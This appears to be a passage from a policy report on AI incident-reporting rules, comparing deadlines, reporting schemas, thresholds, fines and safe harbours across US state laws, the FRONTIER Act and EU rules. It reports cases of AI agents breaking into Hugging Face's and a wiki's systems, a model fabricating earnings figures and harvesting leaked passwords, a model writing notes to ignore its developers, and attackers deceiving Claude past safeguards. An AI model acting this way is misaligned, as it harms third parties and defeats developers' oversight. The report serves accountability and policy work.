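The reporting deadlines start from different events. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start when the company learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

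The difference could have been large in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, so a deadline counted from the company's own conclusion would have fallen on July 23 in New York and August 4 in California, after OpenAI told the public on July 21. But on June 27 its staff had traced a security alert to a hacking test. If officials decided that the facts known that day supported a reasonable belief in loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by June 30, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could reply that its staff saw only a test behaving oddly. To assess that claim, an official would have to read the June alert, which OpenAI would hold.

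None of these deadlines requires a company to look for incidents. Anthropic did not detect Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, so a 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have shortened the 81-day delay by a week or two.

### OpenAI's voluntary timetable

OpenAI adopted its own disclosure rules on September 16, 2026, 11 days after it confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag suspected model misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams then assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed deadline.

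The slowest track has no deadline and will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which led to the rules, would probably be on this track. OpenAI may publish an early notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

The framework is broader than any of the laws. In one of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with it, a model searched public code for other people's leaked passwords to online services, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the data. In another, a model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. Few of these cases would clearly have met a legal reporting threshold, and OpenAI disclosed them voluntarily. It took a long time to disclose some of them, the earliest of which dated from October 2025.

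OpenAI's staff decide which cases qualify. An employee who thinks a case should be public and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders, but nobody outside the company hears the appeal. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, which no court has yet decided, accuse these leaders of overruling safety staff.

Under the laws, too, the company makes the first decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the California and EU rules, describes an internal process in which staff assess each incident and decide whether the company must report it. This is hard to avoid, because officials cannot classify an event they have not heard of. They can check the decision later only if the company keeps a record of the cases it decided not to report.

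### What happened with cyber incidents

American rules on reporting cyberattacks are older, and they show how long it can take before companies have to follow a reporting law. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The act required CISA to write rules that would make companies in sectors such as energy and health care report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, was still describing those deadlines as proposed and advising companies to prepare for them.

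Companies listed on US stock markets already have a separate duty to tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to influence an investor. These filings are public, so outsiders could see UnitedHealth blame a suspected nation state and then drop the claim 15 days later. A confidential report to an agency would not have shown them this change. However, the company decides what is material, and privately owned AI companies do not have this duty.

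The 2022 act contains two provisions that the FRONTIER Act's reporting section lacks. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena. The act also bars a company's report from being used as evidence against it in court. A company that waits for the subpoena has weaker protection, because CISA may pass the information it obtains that way to prosecutors or regulators.

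### Why fixed questions limit slanted wording

A company that writes its own account of an incident can leave out a failed alarm, and few readers will notice. A reporting schema, a fixed set of questions that every report must answer in the same form, makes such omissions visible because the company has to answer each question, write "unknown" or leave a blank.

Fixed questions also make companies separate claims they tend to merge. In the GTG-1002 case, a form with separate lines for the operators' location and their sponsor would have required Anthropic to give its level of confidence and its evidence for each. When every company answers the same questions, officials can also count the answers. They could find out, for instance, whether companies that blame a state leave the line about failed safeguards blank more often than others do.

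The American laws require very little. A California report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research site. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither list includes the cause, the safeguard that failed or the date of the first warning. UnitedHealth's first filing, which mentioned a "suspected nation-state", could serve as the short statement.

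Berman and Oberfield add that in New York a company can qualify its liability by distinguishing what was within its control from what third parties controlled. Such distinctions are often fair, but they also encourage accounts like the one Anthropic first gave in July 2026, which put a misunderstanding with its testing partner near the top.

The FRONTIER Act starts from a similar list but lets the Under Secretary add questions by regulation. The EU's code already goes further, calling for the chain of events, the harm, a root cause analysis and any failure or circumvention of the company's safeguards, with updates and a final report after the first notice. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about attacks on AI agents and concluded that reports should also record which tools an agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much autonomy it had. Without these details,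 an investigator could not reconstruct how a long series of ordinary-looking steps led to a break-in.

### A short schema, filled in for GTG-1002

The schema below has fields for the basis and confidence of the attribution, the attacker's skill, safeguard failures, dates, who found the activity, the harm, the number of similar cases and any corrections. It replaces the word "sophisticated" with factual questions: whether the attacker used a flaw unknown to the software's maker, whether it built its own tools, and how it avoided detection. TalkTalk's attackers would have scored poorly because their method was old and well known. OpenAI's agents would have scored highly on the question about unknown flaws, and the software's maker could confirm the answer.

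The middle column comes from Anthropic's full report and shorter post of November 2025. The last column shows what Anthropic's staff added in interviews and testimony.

| Question | Anthropic's answer in November 2025 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Nothing |
| On what evidence? | **Blank** | Overlap with earlier groups, choice of targets, working hours, a holiday |
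| With what confidence? | High, as one level for country and sponsor together | Nothing |
| Did it use a previously unknown flaw? | None reported | Nothing |
| Did it build its own tools? | Yes, software that fed tasks to Claude; otherwise mostly open-source tools | This was the hardest part of the operation |
| How did it avoid detection? | It deceived the model | It also hid its traffic |
| Which monitoring system missed it at first? | **Blank** | **Blank** |
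| How many of its requests did safeguards stop, and how many did they let through? | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| When was the first signal? | **Blank** | First confirmed attack less than two weeks before detection |
| When did the company detect it? | Mid-September 2025 | Nothing |
| When did it tell victims and authorities? | During the ten days after detection, without exact dates | Nothing |
| When did it tell the public? | November 13, 2025 | Not applicable |
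| Who found it? | Anthropic | An automated system, then investigators |
| What was the harm? | About 30 targets and a "handful" of successful intrusions | Nothing |
| How much data did the group take? | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| How many similar cases has the company found? | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| What has the company corrected? | The speed of the requests, a day later | Nothing |

Six answers in the middle column are blank, and later statements filled two of them. Of the other four, Anthropic may be unable to say how much data the group took, since it saw only what passed through Claude. It could properly answer "Unknown, ask the victims." Naming the monitoring system that failed might help the next attacker, so the company could give that answer to an official in confidence. The last two answers are the number of requests the safeguards stopped and the number of similar cases Anthropic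 had found, and publishing them would give an attacker little useful information.

The questions about dates are especially important because officials can check the answers against logs. A company that gives June 27 as the date of its first signal will struggle to defend that date if its records contain an alert from May, whereas it could defend an adjective indefinitely.

Gomez and colleagues excluded the time taken to detect an incident from their criteria, reasoning that it describes the company's monitoring rather than the event. That makes sense when an official is deciding whether an event is serious enough to act on, but a report meant to show whether the company could have stopped the event should include the detection time.

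### Keeping an event below the threshold

Companies can comply with a reporting law and still avoid reporting an event by classifying it as too small. Gomez and colleagues found that current rules make this easy. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. If criminals used one model to commit 1,000 frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below the $1 billion threshold. By contrast, EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

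Some harms do not occur as separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They suggest the method banks use for fraud, where a firm sets a normal level of losses and reports when losses rise well above it. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, or each would set its own normal level.

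The researchers also identify a problem that no reporting threshold solves. AI developers see the early signs of most incidents but have the least reason to report them, while the people who see the harm rarely know that a model was involved. Even an honest developer that has lost track of an attacker cannot tell whether 50 people were hurt.

An outside verifier could check how a company classified its cases. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed one. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, describing any limits on its access. It would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient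 remedy. That would give it a reason to write down warnings the company would prefer to leave out. OpenAI endorsed the bill, including these outside reviews, in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Companies can also avoid candour when a report has fixed questions, because their lawyers can learn which answers cause no trouble and use them every time. Every root cause then becomes "a configuration error" and every remedy "additional monitoring". Officials can discourage this by asking follow-up questions about a random sample of reports and by requiring a reason for each blank answer. Both measures need staff who understand the answers.

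### Confidential reports, small offices and small fines

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The public will instead get a yearly summary with anonymised totals. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. That summary will not include the Hugging Face intrusion unless OpenAI reported it voluntarily. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the totals may be too small to reveal any pattern. The state must also leave out anything that would compromise a company's security or trade secrets.

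One advantage of confidentiality is that a company is more likely to describe a weak safeguard to an official than to the newspapers. But a confidential report doesn't correct a misleading public one. Under the rules described here, a company could tell the state that a neglected filter had let an attacker in and tell its customers that the attacker was exceptionally skilled. A modest remedy would be to publish a few of the answers, such as the dates and who found the activity, and keep the technical ones private.

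The first account of an incident is also often wrong. Anthropic took about two months to withdraw its explanation that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. A company that discovers such an error in a report to the state of California "may" file a correction but is not required to.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists government resources among the conditions for a reporting scheme that works. California gave the task of reading reports to an office that mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The FRONTIER Act would make the new Under Secretary review every report from a developer, but the fees the bill allows would pay only for registering developers. An office that cannot follow up on a report will tend to accept the developer's account.

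A fine for hiding an event may be too small to matter. In the earlier example, reporting an event cost the company $10 million and being exposed cost $40 million, so it reported only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. California's maximum fine of $1 million would lower that cutoff to 24.4%. The FRONTIER Act's fine would have far more effect because it grows each day. If exposure came 30 days after the deadline, the fine could reach $30 million and lower the cutoff to about 14%. After a year, the cutoff would be about 2.5%. These are maximum fines, and a company owes nothing if its event was below the reporting threshold, so larger fines also give it more reason to argue that the event didn't qualify.

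### Near misses, evidence and safe harbour

GovAI recommends that governments take seven steps: require reports of near misses; extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use; require independent investigation of serious cases; make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it; specify which data companies must preserve; try out safe harbours; and check that companies fix what failed and share the lessons. The first two would have covered OpenAI's June alert. Easier tracing might have let Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents had attacked it.

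The Frontier Model Forum and, for now, the federal agencies prefer that companies share near misses voluntarily, while GovAI wants a duty to report them. Companies have many more near misses than accidents, so a duty to report all of them could overwhelm a small office. But a voluntary scheme will collect the near misses that companies do not mind sharing. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining the two, with mandatory reports for serious events, voluntary ones for the rest, and a channel for the public. The public channel would help because the existing independent databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news stories (CSET, 2025).

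Reports also have uses unrelated to blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several, including discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers set prices.

A report is of little use if the company has deleted the evidence behind it. The federal guidance asks companies to preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. The EU requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for attacks that build up slowly. Anthropic's experience supports their concern. It found the January 2026 incident only after its July 30 report, when a company that deleted transcripts after six months might have had none left from the incident.

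Candid reports also carry the legal risk that leads lawyers to discourage written findings after data breaches. Hoefer points out that they could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A safe harbour would reduce that risk for companies that report promptly and candidly. American aviation has had a version since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes.

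A safe harbour matters most when fines grow daily. Suppose the company in the example has hidden an event for a year under the FRONTIER Act and now owes up to $365 million. Coming forward would cost it that sum plus the original $10 million, and being exposed would cost $405 million. It would confess only if it thought the chance of exposure was more than about 93%. If a safe harbour cancelled the accumulated fine for companies that came forward voluntarily, that threshold would fall to 2.5%. But a company that knew this in advance might hide an event and wait to see whether anyone noticed. Cancelling only part of the fine, and less of it as time passes, would reduce that temptation.

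The condition that a company report candidly is the harder one to enforce, because a company could file quickly, blame a foreign intelligence service, leave out its own lapse and still claim the protection. An official could refuse the protection to any company that, when answering questions about dates, safeguards and similar cases, omitted something its records show it knew. Victims should still be able to sue using other evidence, as families can after a plane crash.

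IAPS, a research institute, proposes a complementary incentive for companies that join a voluntary scheme. Each company would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if it took part in good faith. The government would not have to win a court case to collect the money. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good faith, preferably someone who does not depend on the company for access.
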